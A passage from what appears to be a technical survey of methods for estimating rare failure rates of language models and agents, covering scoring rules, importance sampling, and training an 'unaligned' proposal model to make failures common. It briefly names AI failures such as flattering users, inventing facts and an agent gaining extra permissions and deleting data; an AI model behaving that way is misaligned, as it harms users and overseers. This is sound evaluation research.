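A bound based on fresh evidence would count each stored answer once. Qwen's 16 answers per question make one vote of 16, so the tray template provides 108,000 independent votes. If none of them fails, the upper bound is 5.3/108,000, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard questions, because the probability of seeing no failures is at most e^(−Mμ). The larger gpt-oss cache provides five separate 8-answer votes per question, so a template of 100,000 questions gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ if none fails.

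Those bounds are about two to nine times the published one, and neither establishes five nines at the 99% level. Enumeration does rule out questions that the model always gets wrong, since they would have shown up in the cache, so any remaining failures must be occasional.

### References for events too rare to count

Free-form outputs are too numerous to enumerate. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. The simplest substitute for enumeration is a very large direct sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure how often each token was the model's top choice. They then tested estimators with a budget of 65,536 model calls on tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

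Even 4.3 billion inputs are too few to measure the lowest rates in that range precisely. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times, and Parulekar and Liu put the relative standard error of its reference value at about 48%.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing events whose probability they can calculate more cleverly. In their main test, the event is that a chosen token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position ℓ. The event indicator is therefore a sum over positions:

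f(y) = Σ_ℓ [v is not among the first ℓ − 1 tokens] · [token ℓ is v]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Once the first ℓ − 1 tokens are fixed, so is the first bracket. The expected value of the second is the probability that the model gives to v as its next token, which the model has to calculate anyway in order to generate text. Substituting that probability gives

h(y) = Σ_ℓ [v is not among the first ℓ − 1 tokens] · p(v | first ℓ − 1 tokens)

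Over ordinary runs, h and f have the same average, μ. Suppose an output has three tokens, none of them v, and the model gave v probabilities of 2, 5 and 3 billionths at the three positions. Counting gives 0 for this run, while the first-hit sum gives 10⁻⁸. Every run contributes a nonzero amount, and a single set of runs provides reference values for every token in the vocabulary.

The same idea works for events with several tokens, but less well. If three tokens must all appear, the evaluator replaces only the last step with its probability, and a run contributes nothing unless the other two have already appeared. For a third kind of event, in which a classifier scores the output as profane, Yang and colleagues simply count. The precision of their references varies accordingly:

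| Rarest event of each kind | Ordinary runs | Reference probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, GPT-2 Small, 50-token outputs | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% |
| One token, Gemma-2, 10-token outputs | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3% |
| Three tokens in order, GPT-2 Small | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2% |
| Three tokens in any order, GPT-2 Small | 512,000 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2% |
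| Profanity, GPT-2 Small, 10-token outputs | 512,000 | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
| Profanity, Gemma-2, 10-token outputs | 512,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% |

For the Gemma-2 token, direct counting would need about five trillion runs to match the first-hit reference.

First-hit references don't use a proposal, so they can't miss failures because of a poor one, as the method under test can. But they average over ordinary runs, so they can still miss rare openings that contribute much of a token's probability. Suppose typical openings contribute 10⁻⁹, and one opening with a probability of 10⁻⁸ is followed by the token half the time, contributing another 5 × 10⁻⁹. About 99% of samples of 1,024,000 runs would not contain that opening. In those samples, the reference would be one-sixth of the true probability, and its standard error would not reflect the omission. Enumeration avoids this error because it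 includes every opening.

The events are also artificial, since a realistic failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong data, rarely depends on one token. Yang and colleagues say there are still no reference rates precise enough to test an estimator on realistic failures.

An estimator's error is hard to measure when the reference probability is itself noisy. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates rare failures by working through a series of intermediate levels, and in one experiment its mean relative error against the reference probabilities was 2.6%. The bootstrap intervals for those references extended 27.9% either side on average. If those are 95% intervals, the references themselves are typically about 11% from the true values. The 2.6% therefore shows close agreement with the references but is only weak evidence that the estimates are close to the true probabilities.

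### Scoring an estimate

Given a reference rate μ, an estimator can be scored by its relative squared error, (μ̂/μ − 1)², averaged over repeated estimates. For rare events, this score penalizes large overestimates far more than underestimates. The penalty for an underestimate is at most 1, reached when the estimate is zero, while the penalty is 81 for an estimate of 10μ and 9,801 for one of 100μ. An estimator that always reports zero therefore scores better than one that is exactly right 99.9% of the time and 100 times too high otherwise.

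In the example with two failure regions, sampling from the proposal restricted to region A always gives half the true rate, for a score of 0.25. Adding a 10% defensive mixture makes the estimator unbiased but raises the score to about 2.5. Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. Their estimates for one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰ were the worst in the set and mostly too low, yet that token showed the largest improvement over direct sampling in relative squared error.

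An unstable estimator can also look good simply because a hundred repetitions happen to include none of its huge overestimates.

Yang and colleagues instead use quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method's score is infinite if it finds no failures in more than 5% of its runs. With 10,000 draws in the two-region example, direct sampling finds no failures in 14% of runs, so its score is infinite. The proposal restricted to A scores 0.30, and the defensive mixture scores 0.74.

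Those results show that the score barely penalizes estimates that are wrong by a factor of two, even when they are all wrong in the same direction, and that it excludes the worst 5% of estimates. An estimator could therefore get a perfect score even if it was a million times too low in 4% of its runs.

Wu and Hilton used an older measure, the Itakura-Saito loss, μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1, where μ is the true rate and μ̂ is the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so the same relative error gets the same penalty at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's expected value minimizes the expected loss. Squared error on a log scale lacks this property. Someone who thinks a rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶ has an expected value of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but would minimize the expected squared log error by reporting 10⁻⁵.

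The Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss against the reference values. They held out each token in turn to limit overfitting. Fitting this correction requires true probabilities, so an evaluator facing an unknown rate would have only the uncorrected estimate.

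In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a family of losses that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide which direction of error is worse:

loss = ∫ (t − μ)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂

Multiplying by μ^(α−2) makes the same factor of error cost about the same at every rate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets the balance. Without ε, α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura-Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally. Higher values punish underestimates more:

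| Penalty for an estimate of | 0 | μ/10 | 10μ | 100μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 1 | 0.81 | 81 | 9,801 |
| Absolute log error | infinite | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Power loss, α = 1.5, ε = 0 | infinite | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Itakura-Saito (α = 2, ε = 0) | infinite | 6.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Power loss, α = 3, ε = 0 | infinite | 40.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed danger. An optional weight makes the rarest events count more.

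The choice of ε also matters. With α = 1.5 and the paper's value of ε, 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 when the true rate is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵. A few zero estimates for the more common events can therefore dominate an average, although the rankings in the paper's experiments stayed the same as ε varied over four orders of magnitude.

Changing α altered the rankings. Parulekar and Liu compared their own method with one of Wu and Hilton's, which recombines parts of the model's internal activations and tends to overestimate. Under the symmetric loss, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With α = 2, Wu and Hilton's method did better because the loss penalized overestimates less.

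## Rare failures in a model's own random outputs

The tables of probabilities described earlier suit tasks that come from a template, but in output-space estimation the task is fixed and each case x is a whole output. The model's distribution for each token depends on every token before it. The proposal must also give a distribution for each token, so in practice it is another language model, usually an altered copy of the one under test.

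### One ratio per token

A language model's probability for an output y of L tokens is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. The same is true of the proposal, so the importance weight is a product of token ratios:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y) = ∏ p(y_ℓ | earlier tokens) / q(y_ℓ | earlier tokens)

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a short output probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, while the proposal gives them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The ratios are 1, 0.8 and 0.025, and their product, the weight, is 0.02. The evaluator gets the probabilities by running both models over the same text. The model's probabilities must be the ones the deployed system samples from, after any temperature setting or removal of unlikely tokens.

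Small differences between the model's and the proposal's token probabilities compound over a long output. If the model gives every token of a 200-token failing output 1.05 times the probability that the proposal does, the output's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 1/1.05 for every token of another failing output of the same length, that output's weight is about 1/17,000. The two weights differ by a factor of about 300 million.

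A large total shift is a problem only when different failures get different factors. Raising a failure's frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 10% takes a factor of 10,000, which is only 4.7% per token over 200 tokens. As a rough guide, suppose that among failing outputs of L tokens, the logarithm of each token's ratio is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The in-event ESS is then about e^(−Ls²) times the number of failures. For 200 tokens, that is 61% of the number of failures at s = 0.05, 14% at s = 0.1 and 0.03% at s = 0.2.

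### Choosing among altered copies

Angell and colleagues use a small family of proposals, each a copy of the model with its internal activations shifted in a direction that makes the failure more common. Three numbers define each copy: the strength of the shift, a mixing share and a switching point.

Each token is drawn from α · p + (1 − α) · q, where α is the mixing share, so no token ratio can exceed 1/α. An output's weight is the product of its token ratios, so with α = 0.5 and 200 tokens it could in principle reach 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. This method resembles a defensive mixture, but a defensive mixture caps the weight of the whole output at 1/λ. To get that cap, an evaluator has to choose between the two models once, at the start of each output.

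Another way to limit the weight is to switch models partway through the answer. The altered copy writes the first t tokens and the original model writes the rest, so every later ratio is exactly 1. Twenty tokens with a ratio of 1.05 give a weight of 2.7, while 200 would give about 17,000. This should work best for failures that depend mostly on how an answer begins.

Angell and colleagues pick the three numbers using the same cross-entropy criterion that fits the tables for a template. They generate outputs from randomly chosen members of the family, keep the failures, and weight them to represent the original model. They then choose the settings that give these weighted failures the highest average log probability. Testing another setting requires no new sampling, only one pass of the model copy with that setting over the stored outputs. They ran this selection on 10% of their requests and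 used the selected proposal for all of them, so one proposal had to serve requests whose failures may look quite different.

Angell and colleagues' main test covered five models and 313 requests, and a separate model judged each output. Most estimates from 1,000 proposal draws agreed with reference values from 10,000 direct draws. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Importance sampling also did at least as well as direct sampling for two milder failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, each tested on 20 requests.

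The references are too small to support that saving for the rarest failures. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, a reference of 10,000 draws contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues leave out requests whose reference is zero, so a request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a one in ten chance of staying in the comparison. If it stays, its reference is at least ten times too high. Even at 10⁻³, where the reference contains ten failures on average, the upper end of its 95% interval is nearly four times the lower end.

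The size of the plotted advantage also depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero. Angell and colleagues replace any estimate below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶ and measure errors on a logarithmic scale. If the true failure rate is 10⁻³, 1,000 direct draws have a 37% chance of finding no failures. The resulting estimate of zero is then counted as an error of three orders of magnitude, whereas with a floor of 10⁻⁴ it would be counted as an error of one order of magnitude.

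A check with reworded requests is more persuasive, though it only covers fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rate for 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, then sampled responses directly using the wording with the highest estimate. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once on 61% of requests in that wording, compared with 11% in the original wording. For Phi-4, the figures were 31% and 5%. The estimator had evidently found wordings with much higher failure rates.

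The lowest estimates are less certain. For one request, the estimated failure rate for Phi-4 was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², while a rewording gave 1.5 × 10⁻³. Checking the smaller estimate against a reference would take too much computation. The model may be that reliable on the original wording, or the proposal may have produced only very unlikely failures and missed the more likely ones.

An evaluator can also combine estimates across requests. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a failure rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula closely predicted the results for the other 70%. Requests from real users would be a harder test, because the rewordings were split at random and almost every request in the second group had a close variant in the first.

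### Training a proposal by gradient

The selection above needs failures to compare, and at a rate of 10⁻⁸ even an altered copy of the model may not produce any. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains the proposal on a score that is informative before any failure occurs. The proposal is the original model plus a trainable adjustment to its weights, which can change the model in far more ways than adjusting three numbers can.

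When the event is that a chosen token v appears in the output, the score is the average of ln q(v | earlier tokens) over all positions. If v has a probability of one in a billion at every position, no sampled output is likely to contain it, but the gradient still shows which weight changes would make v more likely.

Following the score alone would concentrate the proposal on a few easy ways of producing v. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

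objective = average of [score(y) − λ · Σ_ℓ KL(q‖p at position ℓ)]

In this formula, λ is the strength of the penalty, not the share of a defensive mixture. If λ is too small, the proposal collapses and the estimates come out far too low. If it is too large, the event stays rare under the proposal.

During training, λ rises when the ESS is below its target and falls when it is above. The adjustment uses the ESS over the whole batch while fewer than 10% of outputs contain the event, and the in-event ESS after that. With the published settings, λ can fall by about 1% per step but rise by at most 0.1%, so the feedback mostly controls how quickly a strong initial penalty relaxes. It responds only to failures that the proposal has produced, and cannot recover a kind of failure that the score ignores.

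Training takes 300 steps of 128 outputs. The evaluator then freezes the proposal, draws a fresh sample and calculates the ordinary weighted estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, both very small models by current standards. Of these, 246 involved a single token, 10 three tokens, and 63 profanity. The next table shows the computation needed to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, for single-token events on GPT-2 Small with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Each figure is a geometric mean over ten events, and the times for the trained proposal include its training.

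| Output length | Draws, trained proposal | Draws, direct sampling | GPU time, trained proposal | GPU time, direct sampling | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660-fold |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949-fold |

The average saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy Yang and colleagues plotted, the strictest of which required estimates within a factor of about three. Some of the stricter results are partly simulated, because when the stored draws did not reach the required accuracy, the team resampled them and, if necessary, added simulated direct draws.

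Estimates from small samples don't quite meet even the loose requirement of being within a factor of ten of the true rate. With 128 draws per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. For an event with a true rate of 10⁻⁸, a typical 95% range would run from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. That is precise enough to rule out a rate of one in a million, but not to tell whether a safety measure has halved the rate.

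The method is faster than direct sampling only for rare events, because training takes a fixed amount of time. For ten-token outputs on GPT-2 Small, training a single-token proposal took as long as 46,000 direct runs. In the three-token tests, the method was slower than direct sampling at an event rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and faster at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The savings were also smaller for these events. The largest saving was 35-fold when the tokens had to appear in a given order. It was 11-fold when they could appear in any order, because a proposal then has to cover every order.

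The score in these tests is also unusually good, because it involves the same token as the event. For a failure such as an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring a necessary part of it, such as the delete command. A score that is too broad wastes draws on outputs that don't count as failures. One that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the proposal may miss whole kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues found larger errors when they applied a proposal trained for one token to either broader or narrower events.

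### Why cross-entropy optimization fell short

Yang and colleagues also tried to train proposals with the cross-entropy method, using the same score. In the classical version, each round generated 128 outputs, kept the 15% with the highest scores, gave them importance weights, and took a gradient step to make them more likely. After 300 rounds they drew 64,000 fresh outputs from each proposal:

| True rate | Hits expected from direct sampling | Hits after cross-entropy training | Share of draws that hit after Iterative Unalignment |
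|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 64 | 62% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7 | 1 | 17% |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 31% |

Cross-entropy training made the most common event about 1.6 times as frequent. A single hit is too little evidence to show that the training had any effect on the other two.

The cross-entropy method uses the score to rank finished outputs and then imitates the best ones. If none of the 128 outputs contains the token, the proposal learns to repeat openings after which the token was slightly more likely. Iterative Unalignment instead takes the derivative of the token's probability at every position, so it can raise that probability directly without an example to copy.

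Dropping the importance weights caused the opposite problem. The proposal concentrated on the high-scoring outputs already sampled, and the estimated rates were far too low. The best variant searched over a single set of numbers added to the model's activations or to its final token scores. Each round tried 128 sets, kept the 30% with the best outputs, and moved halfway towards their average. This gave substantial savings at some accuracy levels for ten-token outputs but none for 50-token outputs. Gradient training of the same numbers produced savings, so the proposal's limited freedom was not the only problem.

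The developers of the competing method designed the training experiment in the table and ran it with one random seed per event, so better tuning might improve the result. The result doesn't contradict the success of Angell and colleagues, who used the cross-entropy criterion for the much easier task of comparing a modest number of ready-made proposals, at failure rates high enough that the pilot outputs already contained failures.

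### Reversing a fine-tune

Developers often train a model to make a failure rarer, and Reichherzer and colleagues use that training to build the proposal. They compare the token probabilities of two checkpoints, one saved before the training and one after, and define a family of distributions p_α along the line through them. The trained model is at α = −1 and the earlier one is at α = 0. Positive values of α extend the line past the earlier model, making the failure even more common than it was before the training.

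The evaluator first has to choose α, which Reichherzer and colleagues do without judging any outputs. They measure the KL divergence between p_α and the earlier model at several values of α, and use it to predict the range over which the logarithm of the failure rate should still rise linearly. They set α to the top of that range, draw 1,024 outputs from p_α and judge each one. The same batch gives two estimates for each checkpoint.

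One is the ordinary weighted estimate. The other extrapolates the failure rate back along the line, which requires its slope. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing outputs:

P(α) = Σ p_α(y), summed over failing y

Differentiating its logarithm gives

d ln P/dα = Σ [p_α(y)/P(α)] · d ln p_α(y)/dα

The term in square brackets is the probability of y among failures. The slope is therefore the average rate at which the log probability of a failing output changes with α. The evaluator can get this rate from the token probabilities it has already computed, so one batch is enough to estimate both the height of the line and its slope.

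For example, suppose 10% of outputs fail at α = 4 and the slope is 1.5. The trained model is five units away, so its estimated rate is 0.1 × e^(−7.5), or 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change this by a factor of e, or 2.7. The estimate will also be wrong if the true curve bends between α = 4 and the trained model. Close to saturation, where nearly every output fails, the curve flattens, so extrapolating from there overestimates the rate.

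Reichherzer and colleagues used extrapolation to estimate 41 failure rates for versions of Qwen3-8B. The lowest rate was a few in 100,000, and each had a direct count of at least five failures. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The total excludes two estimates for one pair of checkpoints, because 698 of the 1,024 outputs in their batch failed and the procedure does not extrapolate when more than half fail. The researchers added that rule after drawing the reference counts for this pair. Without it, the two estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, and the total would have been 37 of 43. Reweighting would have estimated both rates to within 6%.

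### Failures that take several forms

Of the 41 rates, 29 came from tasks in which the model completes a single expression. In one task, the model compares two secret tokens and fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information. Each of these failures takes essentially one form, so a proposal that makes it common produces the same code that the target model occasionally writes. Reweighting did best on these tasks. Reichherzer and colleagues chose α from a judged pilot using the cross-entropy criterion of Angell and colleagues. The typical weighted estimate was then off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but reweighting needed about four times as many judged outputs.

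The other 12 rates came from tasks that require a whole function, which can go wrong in several ways. For each rate, Reichherzer and colleagues checked what share of the failing programs found by direct sampling also appeared among the failures from the amplified model. The table divides each estimate by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match:

| Share of the target's failures also found under amplification | Rates | Extrapolation | Reweighting, same batch | Reweighting, α chosen by cross-entropy |
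|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12% | 3 | 0.12 to 1.31 | 0.013 to 11 | 0.016 to 0.39 |
| 61–82% | 2 | 1.11 to 1.26 | 1.28 to 4.56 | 0.71 to 1.58 |
| 90–100% | 7 | 1.16 to 5.03 | 0.80 to 1.37 | 0.70 to 1.55 |

When amplification reproduced nearly all the target's failures, a reweighted estimate was the closest in every case, and extrapolation was always too high. When amplification reproduced few of them, reweighted estimates could be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction. The low estimates came from samples that lacked the failures that mattered most to the target's failure rate. The one high estimate came from a batch in which a rare failure appeared once and received a huge weight.

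Cross-entropy selection and extrapolation each estimated 10 of the 12 rates within a factor of three, but cross-entropy selection had larger errors on the two it missed. Its reweighted estimates were 63 and 18 times too low, while extrapolation's two misses were 8 times too low and 5 times too high.

The task of writing a function that reads a YAML data file shows how this under-coverage can arise. Training had taught the model to call a safe loading function, so reversing that training should mainly bring back the unsafe one. But in the direct counts for two trained checkpoints, every failure used the safe function and then failed to catch an error. For one of these checkpoints, extrapolation was only 14% too low, though some of that accuracy was probably luck because the slope came from failing programs different from those in the direct counts. For the other, one training step later, the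 estimate was too low by a factor of 8.

An evaluator cannot know the share in the table's first column beforehand, because measuring it requires a large direct sample of the target's failures. More pilot outputs can help with selection. In a separate test on six tasks, reducing the pilot from 32 to 16 outputs per setting caused two pilots to miss an important form of failure, and the 95th-percentile error rose from a factor of 1.84 to a factor of 4.52.

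The best settings for sampling the batch also depend on the estimator. Extrapolating from the settings that the cross-entropy criterion chose gave a median error of 134-fold. Reweighting can use settings where extrapolation fails, because it does not need the log failure rate to follow a straight line. But it can still be inaccurate when the amplification is too strong, as in the earlier 283-fold underestimate.

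### Sampling without a proposal

The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues samples every token from the original model, so it doesn't need token ratios. It pauses generation at several points and shifts computation towards partial outputs that look likely to end in failure, while tracking how much probability each one represents.

For example, suppose 100 partial outputs each carry a weight of 0.01, and two of them look promising. The method sorts them into a promising group with a total weight of 0.02 and an ordinary group with 0.98. It then resamples 50 copies from each group, so each promising copy has a weight of 0.0004 and each ordinary copy has 0.0196. If five of the promising copies end in failure and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimator is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, because resampling preserves each group's total weight.

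The estimate is still imprecise if the groups are poorly chosen. A failure that gives no early sign will usually come from the ordinary group, where each failure adds 49 times as much to the estimate as one among the promising copies. Liu and colleagues form the groups using the model's internal activations, which can carry early information about how an answer will end.

If the definition of failure changes later, an evaluator can apply the new one to the same sample and still get an unbiased estimate, because the weighted outputs represent the original model. But a proposal trained for one kind of failure may produce almost no examples of another.

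Results for this general approach are mixed. Liu and colleagues report better efficiency than direct sampling on several safety tasks. Yang and colleagues tried a related technique that resamples partial outputs according to a short look-ahead. On ten events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. Repeated resampling had filled the batch with copies of a few openings. The weighted ensemble should make that less likely because it guarantees each group a number of places in the batch.

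### What access each method needs

The methods place very different demands on the evaluator:

| Method | Access to the model | Information about the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Finished outputs | A way to judge finished outputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights and token probabilities | Examples of the behaviour, and some failures in the pilot |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights, gradients and token probabilities | A differentiable score that rises as failure becomes more likely |
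| Reichherzer and colleagues | Full token probabilities from two checkpoints with the same tokenizer | Training that changed how often the failure occurs |
| Liu and colleagues | Partial outputs and internal activations | A signal that identifies promising partial outputs |

All of these methods need a judge to decide which final outputs are failures, and importance weights don't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs, a failure with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ will appear to have a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, even if the sampling is perfect.

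A developer usually has the weights and earlier checkpoints, so it can choose a method based on what it knows about the failure. It can select among altered copies of the model if it has examples of the failure but no useful score, or train a proposal distribution if it has a score but no examples. An outside evaluator who receives only finished text has to rely on direct sampling. If the service also lets the evaluator continue partial outputs, the weighted ensemble could work without internal activations by using an external score to group them.

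## Agents that act over many steps

An agent usually completes a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next action, perhaps hundreds of times. The earlier estimator still applies to a whole run, but the evaluator has to choose which sources of randomness to alter. That choice determines how hard the importance weight is to calculate and how much it varies.

### Which terms cancel

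Let x be the task and its starting conditions, aₜ the agent's action at step t, eₜ the environment's response, and hₜ everything that happened before that step. The probability of a run is

p(run) = p(x) · ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) · p(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

Suppose the evaluator draws tasks from a proposal q(x) and otherwise runs the agent as usual. The action and response terms are then the same under both distributions, so they cancel:

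w = p(x)/q(x)

If one kind of refund request makes up 0.01% of the target distribution and 1% of the proposal, every run on it has a weight of 0.01, however many actions the agent takes. The evaluator doesn't need the agent's probabilities, so the method works on a closed model that returns only actions.

Altering only the tasks keeps the agent's action probabilities out of the weight, which is useful because they can be hard for even its developer to determine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times with the sampling temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to rounding differences and changing server load. If the evaluator alters the model's outputs instead of the tasks, the weight includes the action probabilities, and their errors compound over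 every token of every action.

### Weights that multiply over steps

An evaluator may also want to alter the environment during a run, for example by making tools fail more often. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the weight for this case. If d is the real distribution of the disturbance uₜ at step t, and q is the altered one, the agent's terms cancel again and leave

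w = ∏ₜ d(uₜ | hₜ)/q(uₜ | hₜ)

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, each of which times out with probability 0.1%, and the run fails if three or more do. The failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The table shows what happens when the evaluator raises the probability of a timeout:

| Timeout probability per call | Runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (direct sampling) | 0.015% | 665,000 |
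| 3% | 58% | 320 |
| 20% | almost all | 185 million |

When the timeout rate is raised to 20%, nearly every run fails. A typical run then has 20 timeouts and an importance weight of about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. At the real timeout rate, 98% of failures involve exactly three timeouts, but only one altered run in two million has exactly three.

Innes and Ramamoorthy ran into this problem in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), where a simulated car had to brake behind another vehicle using an obstacle detector that was right more than 90% of the time. Each run lasted 100 steps. A crude proposal that detected the obstacle half the time produced 77 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated crash rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. A learned proposal produced 52 crashes and an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The crude estimate was lower by a factor of about 10³³, yet its standard error over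 ten repetitions was just 18%. With ten times as many runs, the crude estimate rose 18,000-fold. The true rate is unknown, because direct sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs and the learned estimate is uncertain by about 76%.

As with token ratios, capping the ratio at each step doesn't cap the product. Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the weights to the power 0.1 while learning the proposal, which turns a 10²⁰-fold difference between weights into a 100-fold one. This can make the proposal less efficient, but it doesn't bias the final estimate, which uses the full weights.

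The evaluator can sometimes avoid a long product. In the timeout example, it could choose the number of timeouts first and then scatter them randomly among the 100 calls. Given that number, the positions have the same distribution under p and q, so only the number affects the weight. If the proposal chooses three timeouts half the time, a run with three timeouts has a weight of 1.47 × 10⁻⁴/0.5, or about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) injects a timeout, rate limit, malformed reply or other temporary error after the model's first tool call, so a proposal over the type of error would also need only one ratio per run.

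### Simulated drivers and robots

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a cross-entropy proposal to a language-model agent that uses tools, even over a set of scenarios small enough to enumerate. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which studies such agents, comes close. It chooses which scenarios to run next to find as many high-impact failures as possible on a fixed budget, but it does not estimate a rare failure rate. The two goals favour different choices, because repeatedly running the scenario known to be most dangerous finds failures fastest but gives no information about the others.

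The direct evidence therefore comes from single answers, such as Kim and colleagues' arithmetic problems, and from older experiments on simulated control. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known driving experiment in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California with six vehicles, one of them under test. They used the cross-entropy method to choose the other vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 numbers that determined how those vehicles drove. They drew all these values before each run, so each run had a single importance weight and they could treat the car under test as a black box.

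A dangerous event meant that the minimum time to collision fell below a threshold. The learned proposal produced between 2 and 20 times as many such events as direct sampling. For a controller that did not use camera images, the results at the strictest threshold were:

| Method | Final runs | Estimated rate | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.3 million | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 25% |
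| Direct sampling | 100,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 71% |
| Cross-entropy proposal | 100,000 | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 45% |

Direct sampling would need roughly 250,000 to 400,000 runs to match the 45%. The cross-entropy method used more than that, 600,000 in total, because learning the proposal took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). It did better on a camera-based controller, whose simulations were 15 times slower. With 20,000 learning runs and 50,000 final runs, 70,000 in total, it reached a relative standard error of 31% at the strictest threshold. Direct sampling would have needed about 90,000 to 180,000 runs to do the same.

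O'Kelly and colleagues used a single proposal in which each quantity varied independently, and they limited how far it could move from normal traffic so that the importance weights stayed stable. The fitted proposal boxed the car in and made the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. The method did not ensure that the proposal also covered other kinds of accident. For the camera-based controller, all four published cross-entropy estimates were between 44% and 67% of the direct estimates. The proposal could have missed a kind of accident, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the direct estimate at the strictest threshold rests on about six events and the four thresholds share the same runs.

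Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, rejected the cross-entropy method because their failure signal was only pass or fail. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to fit a proposal would have taken more episodes than training the agent.

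The evaluators instead used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then drew starting conditions from p and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate, so one with 100 times the predicted failure rate was ten times as likely to be accepted. This screening takes little compute because it doesn't require running the agent. An importance weight corrects the estimate for the selection.

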